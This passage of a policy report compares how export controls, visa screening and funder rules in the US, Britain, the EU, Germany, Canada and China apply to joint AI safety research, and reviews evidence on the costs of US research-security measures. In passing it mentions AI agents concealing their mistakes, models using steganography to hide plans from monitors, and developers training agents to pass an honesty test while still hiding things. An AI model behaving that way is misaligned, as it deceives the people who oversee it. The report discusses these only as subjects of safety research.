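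UCLA was applying two federal policies from 2025. The first, from the National Institutes of Health, covers human biological samples, which AI researchers rarely handle. The second, the Justice Department's Bulk Data Rule, is meant to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data from the six countries. It covers, for example, genomic data on more than 100 people and health data on more than 10,000.

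Most AI safety research uses no sensitive personal data. There is none in a list of trick questions, for example, or in a record of an AI agent's mistakes. Real conversations with chatbots are more likely to contain it, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their debts and where they live. A team studying how models respond to users in a mental-health crisis could easily collect enough health data to come under the rule.

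The Justice Department's rule is narrower than UCLA's announcement might suggest. It mainly restricts commercial dealings, such as selling data or licensing access to it. The department gives the example of an American who exchanges genomic data with a researcher in a country of concern while they write a journal article together. This is not a prohibited sale if it involves no payment of any kind. The rule also exempts transactions under a federal grant, though the grant may have its own restrictions.

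An email to UCLA's staff describes the federal requirements as a prohibition on sharing, so they might not learn of these exceptions from it. The university has good reason to be careful, because it received the Pentagon's order to review its foreign partnerships only two months earlier. More than a dozen other universities have also acted on the federal data restrictions. A researcher who reads only the announcement may not ask the export-control office about a joint safety project, even though the office may well approve it.

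### What private money avoids

Philanthropic foundations and AI companies pay for much of the research on AI safety, so many projects can avoid the conditions on federal grants. OMB says its proposal would not stop anyone from using non-federal money to work with foreign partners. Other rules vary on this point.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would private funding avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
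| Disclosure and training | In force | Yes, unless the researcher also seeks federal money |
| Pentagon ban on funding work with listed institutions | In force | Yes, though the Pentagon is pressing universities to end such partnerships |
| Wolf Amendment | In force | Yes |
| NSF ban on listed partners | Planned | Yes for a separate project, but not for posts at listed institutions or support from them |
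| Section 200.220 | Blocked through 11 December | Yes, if the project uses no federal money |
| Bulk Data Rule | In force | No, and private projects lack the exemption for federal grants |

If a foundation agreed to pay for the professor's work with Fudan, she would still have to keep it separate from her federal grants. If a student on an NSF salary spends a week on the joint test, or the team runs it on computers paid for by a federal grant, federal money has arguably supported the collaboration. Ropes & Gray advises universities to inventory their foreign partnerships, even those without direct federal funding, because OMB's proposal also covers indirect costs. A well-funded group can buy computers and hire staff just for the joint work, but a small one may find it simpler to end the collaboration.

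Export controls apply regardless of who funds the research, and a university can always refuse a project. The Pentagon's August order put UCLA's eligibility for federal research funding at risk, not just the grants of individual professors. A compliance officer there would have to weigh one foundation's grant for a safety project against the possible loss of a large part of the university's research budget.

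## How do Britain, Europe, Canada and China screen the same work?

The professor would face different rules for her test of whether AI agents conceal their mistakes if she worked in Edinburgh, Munich or Toronto. In any of these cities she could probably keep her partner at Fudan University, but she may soon be unable to do so with American federal money. British officials would look at the technology and at any Chinese researcher who came to Edinburgh. A German funder would expect her to judge the project as a whole, and a Canadian funder would check it against two lists. Her partner in Shanghai has to satisfy Chinese rules in every case.

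### Export licences in Britain

British export controls, like American ones, start from lists of technologies. Under the government's guidance *Export controls applying to academic research*, an academic may need a licence to send software or technology abroad if it is linked to a listed item, or if she knows or suspects that the recipient wants it for weapons of mass destruction. Since 2022 the government has also been able to require a licence for unlisted technology that might reach a military user in China. Breaking these rules can lead to ten years in prison. A program that checks whether an AI agent admits its mistakes is probably not on the lists, so the Edinburgh group could send it to Fudan without a licence unless something about the partner caused concern.

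Britain has no deemed-export rule, so a Chinese student in Edinburgh could read a chip company's controlled documents without an export licence.

However, the British rule on unpublished drafts is stricter than the American one. An American author who intends to publish can send a draft to a co-author in Beijing. Britain does not treat controlled research as in the public domain until the public can read it, so an author needs a licence to send it overseas for peer review before publication. This would hardly affect the test of AI agents, but it could affect a group that measures what models know about dangerous pathogens.

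Imperial College London tells its researchers that material is not in the public domain if people have to register for it or if only certain people can have it. Safety researchers sometimes put a test behind a registration form to keep its questions out of models' training data. If the test contained controlled information, they would lose the public-domain exemption by doing so. Imperial also warns that publishing controlled technology to get round the controls might be a crime. British researchers therefore have less reason than Americans to think that publishing hazardous information is legally safer than withholding it.

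### Is safety research "basic" research?

Britain and the European Union both exempt basic scientific research from their controls on dual-use technology. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation defines this research as experimental or theoretical work done principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not directed primarily at a specific practical aim. British law has much the same definition, but under the government's narrower guidance the work must be "solely" to add to human knowledge and must not address a specific technical problem.

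The American exclusion depends on publication, so it covers applied research too. The European test of purpose is awkward for AI safety research, which almost by definition has a practical aim. A study of how neural networks come to represent ideas could well count as basic research. But a method for stopping a model from deceiving its users looks more like the solution to a technical problem, even though the study might do more to make models powerful.

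British officials suggest using technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a proven system. Work is more likely to qualify as basic research if it falls at levels 1 to 3, or if its only intended output is a peer-reviewed journal article. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* adds that the research should have no links to industry and no collaborator who claims the intellectual property or sets conditions on publication. A project that depended on an AI company's unreleased model would fail Warwick's test, even if the science were fundamental.

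Most safety researchers will never need this exemption because their work is not on a control list. It matters for research on chips, encryption and dangerous capabilities, but it does not cover military technology. British officials can also set it aside if they are worried about the user or the destination.

Most dual-use technology moves freely between EU member states, so a group in Munich could share controlled work with one in Paris. The EU regulation can also apply to technical help that a European gives a visitor from outside the EU. This provision is much narrower than the American deemed-export rule because it mainly covers cases where the authorities have warned of a weapons or military use.

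### A certificate for the visiting researcher

Britain checks many foreign researchers before they start work. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), citizens of non-exempt countries need a certificate to do postgraduate research in listed subjects. The scheme is meant to keep knowledge out of programmes for advanced conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan and every EU member, but not citizens of China or India.

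The listed subjects for research include artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering and mathematics. A Chinese doctoral student who wanted to study deception in AI agents at Edinburgh would therefore need the same certificate as one who wanted to design missiles. Taught master's degrees require a certificate in only seven fields, mostly in engineering and the physical sciences, so she could take a taught master's in AI without one.

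The certificate is free, and the University of York's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* tells researchers to allow at least two weeks. A colleague visiting briefly from Fudan would need one before starting any work. A student whose research proposal changes has to apply for a new certificate within 28 days. That could be a nuisance in AI safety, where a new model can change a thesis plan within months.

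ATAS covers employees in Britain only if their employer is also licensed to sponsor foreign students, as universities are and AI companies generally are not. A Chinese engineer could join a company in London and work on its most advanced model without a certificate, while a Chinese postdoctoral researcher at a nearby university would need one to study a published model. The scheme fits AI poorly because it dates from a time when universities held most of the knowledge that worried the government.

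### Trusted Research and a warning from MI5

The rest of the British system relies mostly on universities to check their own partners. The government's National Protective Security Authority publishes guidance, called Trusted Research, that advises academics to find out who a partner is, who pays for the work and what could happen to the results. The government set up a Research Collaboration Advice Team in 2021 to answer universities' questions about particular projects.

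Guidance becomes an obligation when a funder writes it into a grant. *Trusted research and innovation* sets out how UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, does this. AI is one of 17 areas that the government considers sensitive under its investment-screening law, and research in these areas undergoes extra checks to identify risks and reduce them proportionately. The professor would have to explain how she had vetted Fudan and what she would do about any risk she found, but she would not have to drop Fudan just because its name appeared on a list.

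The British government rarely names organisations of concern in public, but on 30 September 2026 MI5, its domestic security service, issued an "espionage alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute, which it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026), MI5 found that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the institute. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told universities to end all arrangements with the institute.

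The alert has legal consequences. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) explains that under the National Security Act 2023, a person commits a crime by giving material help to a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know that their conduct would help it. After the alert, an academic who took the institute's money would find it hard to claim ignorance.

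The suspect research included work on AI, cybersecurity and steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text or image. AI safety researchers also study steganography, because a model might use it to hide its plans from the people who monitor it. A spy agency could use the same techniques to conceal its own messages. MI5 has not published details of the projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involved AI safety. But the case shows that researchers with a harmless purpose cannot assume their partners share it.

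It also exposes a weakness in checking partners by name. The institute sometimes used another name, and the academics' direct partner could be an ordinary Chinese university. MI5 asked researchers to make sure the institute was not the ultimate source of the money. Wonkhe points out that the source is very hard to trace, and that Britain has no national database of international research projects.

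### Britain's missing strategy

The government has been preparing Britain's first Research Security Strategy, and Universities UK, which represents universities, expected it before the end of 2026. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) still described it as upcoming in late September, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. A commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank in London, says the strategy will probably expand the Research Collaboration Advice Team. The commentary recommends going further, because even academics in harmless fields can give an adversary access to colleagues who do sensitive work.

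In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *China and the UK economy* (2026) that the government had no working framework for dealing with China. It called for one that combines threat assessments with cost-benefit analysis, and for more resources for research security. Its members also believe that a slow system makes cautious universities give up valuable partnerships, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026).

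Such a framework could help a joint safety project, since officials would finally have to weigh its benefits against its risks. But the committee was mainly concerned with trade, investment and growth. A test that catches deceptive AI agents would benefit the public in many countries but might not produce any British income, so officials who counted only commercial gains would still undervalue it.

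### The European Union's four factors

The EU leaves research security largely to its member states and their universities. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) is not binding, but all 27 governments agreed to it. It recommends that institutions judge the risk of an international project from a combination of four factors:

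- the European institution's own strengths and weaknesses, such as financial dependence on a partner
- the field of research, and whether it involves critical knowledge or sensitive data and equipment
- the country where the partner is based, including its human rights record and any policy of turning civilian research to military use
- the partner organisation, its military links and what it intends to do with the results

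The test of AI agents would raise several concerns on this form. AI is one of four technologies whose risks the EU decided to assess first, China has the kind of civil-military policy that the recommendation describes, and Fudan is a large university with many departments to check. However, no single factor is decisive. A professor in Leiden could argue that the test is open, reveals little about how to build an agent and involves no secret data.

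The recommendation also defines risk more broadly than most American rules do. Besides technology leaks, it covers foreign influence that leads researchers to censor themselves, and the use of research to suppress fundamental rights. For example, a method for making chatbots refuse dangerous requests could help a government make them refuse political questions. A European university that followed the recommendation would have to consider that risk even if no export control applied.

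Several of its principles favour cooperation, including the aim "to manage rather than to avoid risk" and the rule that safeguards should go no further than necessary. For a high-risk project, a funder can ask the applicant to get assurances from the partner, and the agreement should include an exit clause in case the partner breaks its terms. Universities can also restrict sensitive laboratories and data to people who need them. A safety project could use these measures to share its published test with the partner while withholding a company's unpublished model.

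The European Commission's *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026) gives reasons to work with scientists in high-risk countries: science does best when talented people can work together, and governments may want to keep a dialogue going with countries that do not share their values. Yet all four factors in the recommendation measure risk. The recommendation mentions benefits only where it asks governments to set up advice services that help institutions weigh "opportunities and risks". It includes no method for weighing them, although the Commission planned to publish more practical guidance on risk appraisal in 2026.

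The Council also wants policies to be "country-agnostic", meaning they should address risks wherever they come from. This approach avoids stigmatising Chinese scientists and may help officials notice new threats, but it is hard to apply consistently. The Commission's report calls for analysis of the threats from particular countries, and since 2023 the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, has barred organisations based in China from its "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market.

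Advice varies between member states. Since 2022, the Netherlands has had a national contact point where researchers can ask about foreign partners, and the intelligence services contribute to it. Denmark's security service regularly meets representatives of all the country's universities. Intelligence and security services can tell a university things it could not find through an internet search, which makes case-by-case judgement more realistic.

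### Germany weighs each project

Germany relies most on judgement. In September 2023 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest funder of university research, issued recommendations on risks in international cooperation. They contain no list of forbidden partners, and a difficult partner does not automatically rule a project out. Applicants and their universities should consider the subject of the research, the partner and the conditions of the collaboration, then weigh the opportunities against the risks.

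In Munich, the professor could therefore argue that AI agents from Chinese developers are used around the world, that Fudan's researchers know them well, and that a shared test would help people in both countries notice when an agent hides its mistakes. The American forms have no place for this argument. She would also have to be frank about the risks, such as a developer training an agent to pass the test and still conceal things.

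German universities can also take hard cases to committees for ethics in security-relevant research. The DFG and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, have encouraged research institutions to set up these committees, and more than a hundred have done so. The committees consider research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm to people, their freedom or the environment. Their members, who usually come from several disciplines, advise researchers on whether to go ahead and what precautions to take.

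Such a committee would be well suited to reviewing dangerous-capability evaluations. It could, for example, advise a group to share its scores with Fudan but keep the reference answers in Munich. Its opinion would not replace an export licence. A committee of biologists, lawyers and engineers might also know little about AI. Committees at different universities could reach different conclusions about the same project, and a small institution may have trouble finding anyone qualified to judge it.

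The DFG has made at least one large exception to its case-by-case approach. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it suspended its joint projects with Russian institutions, whatever their subject. A funder that normally judges projects individually may still ban them all when relations break down, which is also when contact between safety researchers might be most useful.

### Canada's two lists

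Canada combines a list of technologies with a list of institutions. Its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied since May 2024 to grants from the main federal funders. Funders refuse an application if the research aims to advance a listed technology and a researcher involved in the funded work is affiliated with, or receives support from, a listed institution.

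Canada's technology list has 11 categories, one of which covers AI and big data, including machine learning and language processing. The list of institutions had about a hundred names when the government first published it in January 2024, all in China, Russia and Iran. Most have military or security links, so a civilian university such as Fudan appears to have been outside the original list. In that case, a professor in Toronto could have kept working with her partner there. If the government added Fudan to the list, she could still work with it on medieval history under a federal grant, but probably not on AI.

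The word "advance" could matter a great deal for safety research, because the policy is aimed at projects that develop a sensitive technology further and does not cover those that only use an existing one. A group that runs a published test on published models could plausibly say that it only uses machine learning, while a group that invents a new training method to make agents more honest is advancing it. This distinction does not separate safe work from dangerous work, since a new training method might be harmless and a test might reveal a serious weakness.

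Canada's policy is narrower than the US National Science Foundation's planned ban, which would apply to listed partners whatever the subject. It is also easy to follow, because researchers can check two public lists before applying. But if a project meets both conditions, the funder does not consider how useful it would be. Separate Canadian guidelines from 2021 do require an individual risk assessment for projects with private companies, and the applicant can propose ways to reduce the risk.

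### The Chinese side of the project

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including technical data. It applies when a controlled item leaves the country and also when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreign person or organisation, so a Chinese researcher may need a licence to share technology with a foreigner. This makes it more like the American deemed-export rule than the British system. When deciding whether to grant a licence, officials consider national security and national interests, the sensitivity of the item, the destination and the end user.

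Most of China's explicit controls on AI are in a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. In 2020 the commerce and science ministries added speech synthesis, systems that recommend content to individual users, and "AI interactive interface technology". The ministries were widely thought to have the sale of TikTok in mind. The last entry includes speech recognition and "interactive understanding", a phrase vague enough that it might cover chatbots.

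The test of AI agents does not obviously match any of these entries. Fudan might have to apply twice if it wanted to share an unpublished speech model for its partners to test. Under the technology export rules, the owner of a restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before it enters substantive negotiations with a foreign party, and then apply for the licence after signing a contract. This procedure suits a sale much better than a research project, in which the partners often work out what they need as they go along.

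When China's Commerce Ministry announced controls on rare-earth technology in October 2025, it exempted technology in the public domain and in basic scientific research, as European rules do. It is less clear whether a university could rely on the same exemption for an AI entry in the older catalogue.

China's data rules contain a more useful exception, introduced in March 2024 when the country's internet regulator relaxed its limits on sending data abroad. Data from academic cooperation can leave without a security assessment if it contains no personal information and no "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Records of an AI agent's mistakes on invented tasks should qualify. Conversations with real users would be harder to share. An organisation that sends sensitive personal data on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year needs a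 state security assessment, and for smaller numbers it usually needs a standard contract or a certificate. The US Bulk Data Rule has the same threshold for health data, so a large set of conversations about mental health could face restrictions whether it was sent from China to the US or from the US to China.

Some Chinese restrictions apply to people, and the government has not published them as rules, so a foreign partner cannot look up who needs permission to attend a workshop or why permission was refused. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might reveal secrets or be detained by the Americans. The next month The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not travel freely because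 the company's owner held their passports. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and concern prominent people in industry, so they are weak evidence of the restrictions on an ordinary professor at Fudan.

In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports. Manus develops AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. A takeover worth billions of dollars has little in common with a joint paper, but a Chinese company that wants to give foreign safety researchers access to an unreleased agent now has reason to ask the ministry first, even if its staff and computers are abroad.

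One part of the Chinese system, ethics review, does take benefits into account. Under measures that took effect in December 2023, institutions must review certain kinds of research, including AI research that could raise serious ethical problems. Reviewers consider whether the work has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits. International projects within the scope of the measures must pass the ethics review that each partner's country requires. Ethics approval does not replace an export licence, but because of the review, a Chinese university may already have a written account of why a safety project is worth doing.

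### Passing both sides' rules

British export guidance reminds researchers that a partner's government will very likely have controls of its own and that they need to comply with those as well. In practice, the partners have to check every transfer in the direction in which it travels. Suppose the professor in Edinburgh and her colleague at Fudan plan four exchanges:

1. Edinburgh sends Fudan the unpublished code for the test. British export controls apply. If the code includes unpublished material from an American company, American controls may apply too.
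2. Fudan sends back records of how Chinese agents behaved. Chinese data rules apply, and technology controls may apply if the records reveal how an unreleased agent works.
3. A researcher from Fudan spends three months in Edinburgh. She needs an ATAS certificate from the British government and leave from her own university.
4. The two groups publish the test and the results together. Most of the export controls then fall away for the published material, though the funders' conditions remain.

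The stricter government decides what happens at each step, and a refusal at one step may disrupt the others. If the visiting researcher could not get a certificate, for instance, the groups might have to email more unpublished code, which would make the export rules apply more often. The partners also have to wait for the slowest review. Two weeks for a British certificate is tolerable, but an open-ended inquiry in Beijing could continue until after the model the groups wanted to test had been replaced.

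Nobody coordinates these decisions. A British official who approves the code has no reason to tell a Chinese official that the project would make AI agents safer, and neither government recognises the other's checks. The simplest solution is to design the project around published code, invented data and open-weight models, so that few transfers need permission.

### Names, technologies or judgement

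| System | What it screens | Who decides | Can the project's benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British export licensing | Listed technologies, end use and end user | Government | Not in deciding whether a licence is needed |
| ATAS | Nationality and subject, then the person | Government | No explicit place for them |
| Trusted Research | Each partnership | University and funder | Yes, informally |
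| EU recommendation | Four risk factors together | University and funder | Yes, but without a method |
| German recommendations | Subject, partner and conditions | University and funder | Yes, explicitly |
| Canadian grant policy | Listed technology plus listed institution | Funder | No, if both conditions are met |
| Chinese technology controls | Listed technologies, end use and end user | Government | Perhaps, as a national interest |
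| Chinese ethics review | Research that raises ethical problems | Institution, sometimes with outside experts | Yes |

A list of named organisations is quick to use and treats every applicant alike. It works best when an entire organisation is dangerous, as MI5 believes is true of the China General Technology Research Institute. It works badly for a large university where only some of the research is a concern, and it misses funders that use someone else's name to hide their involvement.

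Lists of technologies come closer to what a government wants to protect, provided the entries are precise. A researcher can tell whether an export-control entry for a particular kind of chip applies to her work. But "artificial intelligence", as it appears in ATAS and on the Canadian list, covers almost everything in the field and doesn't distinguish a test for honesty from a better guidance system. Canada limits the problem by requiring a match on both lists, which means most civilian partnerships aren't affected.

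Only case-by-case judgement lets reviewers give real weight to a project's benefits, and the German recommendations support this most clearly. They are also harder to apply. Refusing a project is safer for a university than approving it, as it is for American officials, so a compliance office advised to weigh benefits against risks may refuse whatever looks risky. Expert committees and advice from the security services can make refusal less automatic, because the university no longer has to decide alone.

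## What have research-security rules prevented, and what have they cost?

American investigators have uncovered thefts from companies and have found many academics who hid payments or posts in China. Few of the public cases show that a joint university project harmed the United States. The harm to research from the rules is easier to measure, and many of the scientists affected had never been under investigation. After 2018, American researchers with Chinese partners lost funding and citations relative to their colleagues and were more likely to stop publishing.

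### What investigators found

The US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage, and dropped the name in early 2022. The department said that around 60 per cent of all trade-secret theft cases had "at least some nexus to China", according to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022). The figure is a share of cases, not losses, and "some nexus" could include weak links.

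Trade secrets mostly belong to companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and software. The case shows that people do steal valuable AI technology for use in China, but rules about grants and co-authors would not have stopped Ding, because he took the files from his own employer.

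In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking universities about hundreds of scientists. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, counted the cases known by July 2021. They involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90 per cent concerned money or activities in China. Most of the scientists had allegedly failed to disclose foreign support when they applied for federal grants. Some lost their funding or their jobs.

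Concealment is wrong because a funder that does not know about a researcher's second salary cannot judge whether someone else has a claim on the results. But concealment does not prove that anything leaked. In the best-known conviction, a jury found Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, guilty in December 2021 of tax offences and of lying to federal officials about his ties to a Chinese talent programme. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets.

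Other cases collapsed. By 2022 the China Initiative had openly investigated about 150 academics and criminally charged about two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Authorities arrested one of those charged, MIT mechanical engineer Gang Chen, in January 2021. His laboratory closed, his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge against him.

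The evidence on military links includes the Stanford professor's papers that drew congressional letters in February 2026. They show that American public money supported work with a partner that the government now restricts. They don't show what the partner gained beyond publicly available results, although working together can also pass on skills. MI5's September 2026 alert is more troubling because it alleges that Chinese intelligence secretly paid for the research, but MI5 has not said what the projects gave away.

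People who favour tighter rules know that the public evidence is thin. Wired-Gov's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* says British universities are under "sustained and serious threat" but concedes that anonymised case studies do not persuade most academics. Security services have good reasons to keep details secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that the threat is small. People may also fill the gap with inference. Issues in Science and Technology's *Balancing Research Security and Openness* says it is easier to quote Chinese government speeches than to find out how scientists in China respond to them and whether joint projects change as a result.

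### Fewer citations, less money

Several teams have estimated the costs by comparing American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked only with colleagues in other countries, before and after US-China relations worsened. This comparison isolates the extra change among scientists with Chinese partners, because anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general fall in research funding, cancels out.

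Jia and colleagues applied this method to the life sciences. They followed 35,140 senior researchers who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had partners in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by only about 2 per cent relative to the second group's, but citations to the first group's papers fell by about 10 per cent. The team could not tell whether the work had become worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite it.

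The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, though lockdowns in China may have made it worse later. It was no greater at universities with a publicly known investigation than at others, which suggests that the investigations changed the behaviour of many people beyond the 214 known cases. Two of the 12 scientists the team interviewed had lost NIH funding for several years. Others had not been investigated but feared that any mistake in their paperwork would attract scrutiny, and several were reluctant to start new projects with Chinese institutions.

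Federal funding followed a similar pattern across science and engineering. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had not. From 2019, the first group received on average 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the comparison predicted. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group were still publishing, against 95 per cent of the second. Those who stopped were concentrated in fields such as engineering, computing, mathematics and physics. Continued publication is an imperfect measure for AI, since a computer scientist who joins a secretive company may also stop publishing.

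Many of these scientists changed topics. Gang Chen, for instance, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. The gap in federal funding between the two groups disappeared among those who switched, while those who did not switch lost more funding. Scientists chose whether to switch, so switching may not be what protected them. Researchers of Asian descent and those early in their careers gained no clear protection, and in the most sensitive fields the scientists who switched lost even more. One of those fields was electronics, sensors and digital hardware, which probably includes some of the research needed to detect tampering with AI chips.

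### Students who stayed away and scientists who left

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used online CVs to study people who had not yet published. It estimates that after 2016 ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes in science and engineering, and that those who did enter became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries. Among ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States, output fell by 8 to 11 per cent and the rate at which people stopped publishing rose by 10 per cent.

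The date matters because 2016 was two years before the China Initiative. The team also found effects on people investigators were unlikely to pursue, including ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and some with no professional ties to China. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility did more than formal rules to drive people away. If they are right, critics who blame research-security rules for the whole loss overstate their case, and repealing the rules would not by itself bring the students back.

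Surveys connect some of the fear to the investigations. Xie and colleagues questioned 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them, most because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. The researchers warn that their sample was not random and probably exaggerates the harm, though two similar surveys had comparable results.

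Only a small share of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States left, far fewer than considered it. The same team used the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to estimate how many moved back to China each year. By 2018, before the Initiative could have had much effect, the annual number of junior scientists returning was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields, so the Initiative may have sped up an existing trend. One scientist who returned was Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a leading computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University.

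Student exchange between the United States and China has kept falling. Chen (2026) reports in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* that 265,919 Chinese students were in the United States in 2024–25, down from a peak of 372,532 five years earlier. The number of Americans studying in China fell from about 11,000 in 2019 to fewer than 2,000. The pandemic and the improvement of China's universities must explain part of the decline.

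The US government has acknowledged some of the damage. *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, then director of NIH, as saying that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers.

### What happened to joint papers

American and Chinese scientists began publishing fewer papers together in 2019. According to *Changes in co-publication patterns*, the drop was larger than the one between Chinese and EU scientists and began before the pandemic, which suggests a political cause. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* puts the fall at about 20 per cent in recent years, with the steepest declines in the most sensitive areas of engineering.

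*The Securitization of Science* (2026) challenges the idea that the rules reduce collaboration mainly in sensitive fields, as a well-aimed policy should. It examines Chinese publications in 27 subject categories from 2018 to 2025 and finds that the share with foreign co-authors fell in every category, in a pattern that did not fit scientists being deterred from sensitive subjects. China's effort to build up its own science could explain such a broad decline. This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that collaboration with Americans fell most in sensitive fields, because it covers co-authors from all foreign countries.

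The same paper reports that security-sensitive words became rarer in the titles and abstracts of computer science papers with Chinese authors, while they became more common in the field worldwide. These researchers may have moved to safer topics, or they may have described the same work more cautiously. If they only changed their descriptions, the rules would have made the research harder for officials to identify without stopping it.

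American medical researchers have not withdrawn from international collaboration in general. *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health* reports that the share of NIH-funded papers with a foreign co-author peaked at 34.1 per cent in 2018 and was still 31.9 per cent in 2023.

AI safety is a small field, and the evidence on it is older. In figures from Bucknall and colleagues, China remained the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers through both the China Initiative and the pandemic, though the number of joint papers could have fallen without changing that ranking. The figures stop at 2022 because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete, so they end before Zhipu and the Beijing Academy were added to the Entity List and before the funding bans of 2026. Most American safety papers have no foreign author, so even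 a complete break with China would directly affect only a minority of them.

### Scientists apply their own discount

Some of the resistance to joint work comes from scientists themselves. In a 2026 experiment, Alexander Furnas and colleagues asked 7,154 American scientists about a hypothetical grant proposal that had passed peer review. The proposal was identical for all participants, except that the foreign partner was in Germany for some and in China for the rest. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports their answers alongside those of 1,249 officials and foreign-policy experts.

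| Response to the proposal | Scientists: Germany | Scientists: China | Policy experts: Germany | Policy experts: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it without conditions | 48% | 30% | 68% | 28% |
| Reject it | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 12.6% |

The gap appeared in all four fields tested, including environmental science, and among scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues before. SCCEI calls this a bias. It could also be a reasonable response to a real difference in risk, since scientists most often wanted conditions ruling out military affiliation and use in surveillance. Only about one in thirty of the authors originally sampled took part, so the percentages may not represent American science as a whole. The comparison between the two countries is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned a version to read. Few scientists rejected the Chinese project outright, and most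 would have funded it with safeguards, which is more permissive than the bans American funders adopted or proposed in 2026.

MIOIR's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes how a University of Manchester team used publications to identify British academics with international partners, then surveyed a large number of them and interviewed some in depth. Times Higher Education reported in September 2026 that the academics were critical of tighter security measures and that, according to the team, these measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration. This is good evidence of how researchers see the rules, but weaker evidence of how many worthwhile projects Britain has lost, because people who find a procedure annoying may still complete it.

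The American proposal to restrict work with China under every federal grant had drawn nearly 500,000 public comments by 13 July 2026. According to China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026), The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found that at least 88 per cent opposed the proposal. About 6 per cent supported it, mostly through one form letter submitted more than 2,300 times.

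These numbers show widespread opposition and little organised support. People who expect to lose from a rule are the most likely to write, so the numbers can't be read as a poll. Many also objected to parts of the proposal that had nothing to do with China, such as the larger role for political appointees. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) quotes the American Association for the Advancement of Science as saying that the changes would hand "an easy victory to nations like China". Both newspapers belong to the Chinese state and have an interest in the story, but the opposition they describe is real.

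### Why experts still disagree

Experts who have seen this evidence still draw opposite conclusions. In November 2026, Brookings published *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, an exchange between people who disagree about whether the United States should become more open or more closed to China in science. Much of the wider dispute is about who gains from joint projects.

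*The Nature of the Geopolitical Challenge* (2025), part of the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, presents one argument for tighter policy. A professor may benefit from a Chinese partner who brings money and good students, but her university and her country may not. On this view, the United States should insist on reciprocity and impose consequences when the other side withholds data. This is a fair criticism of studies that measure the harm from research-security rules by scientists' own citations. But it supports demanding better terms more than a ban, since a country can't insist on reciprocity in projects it forbids.

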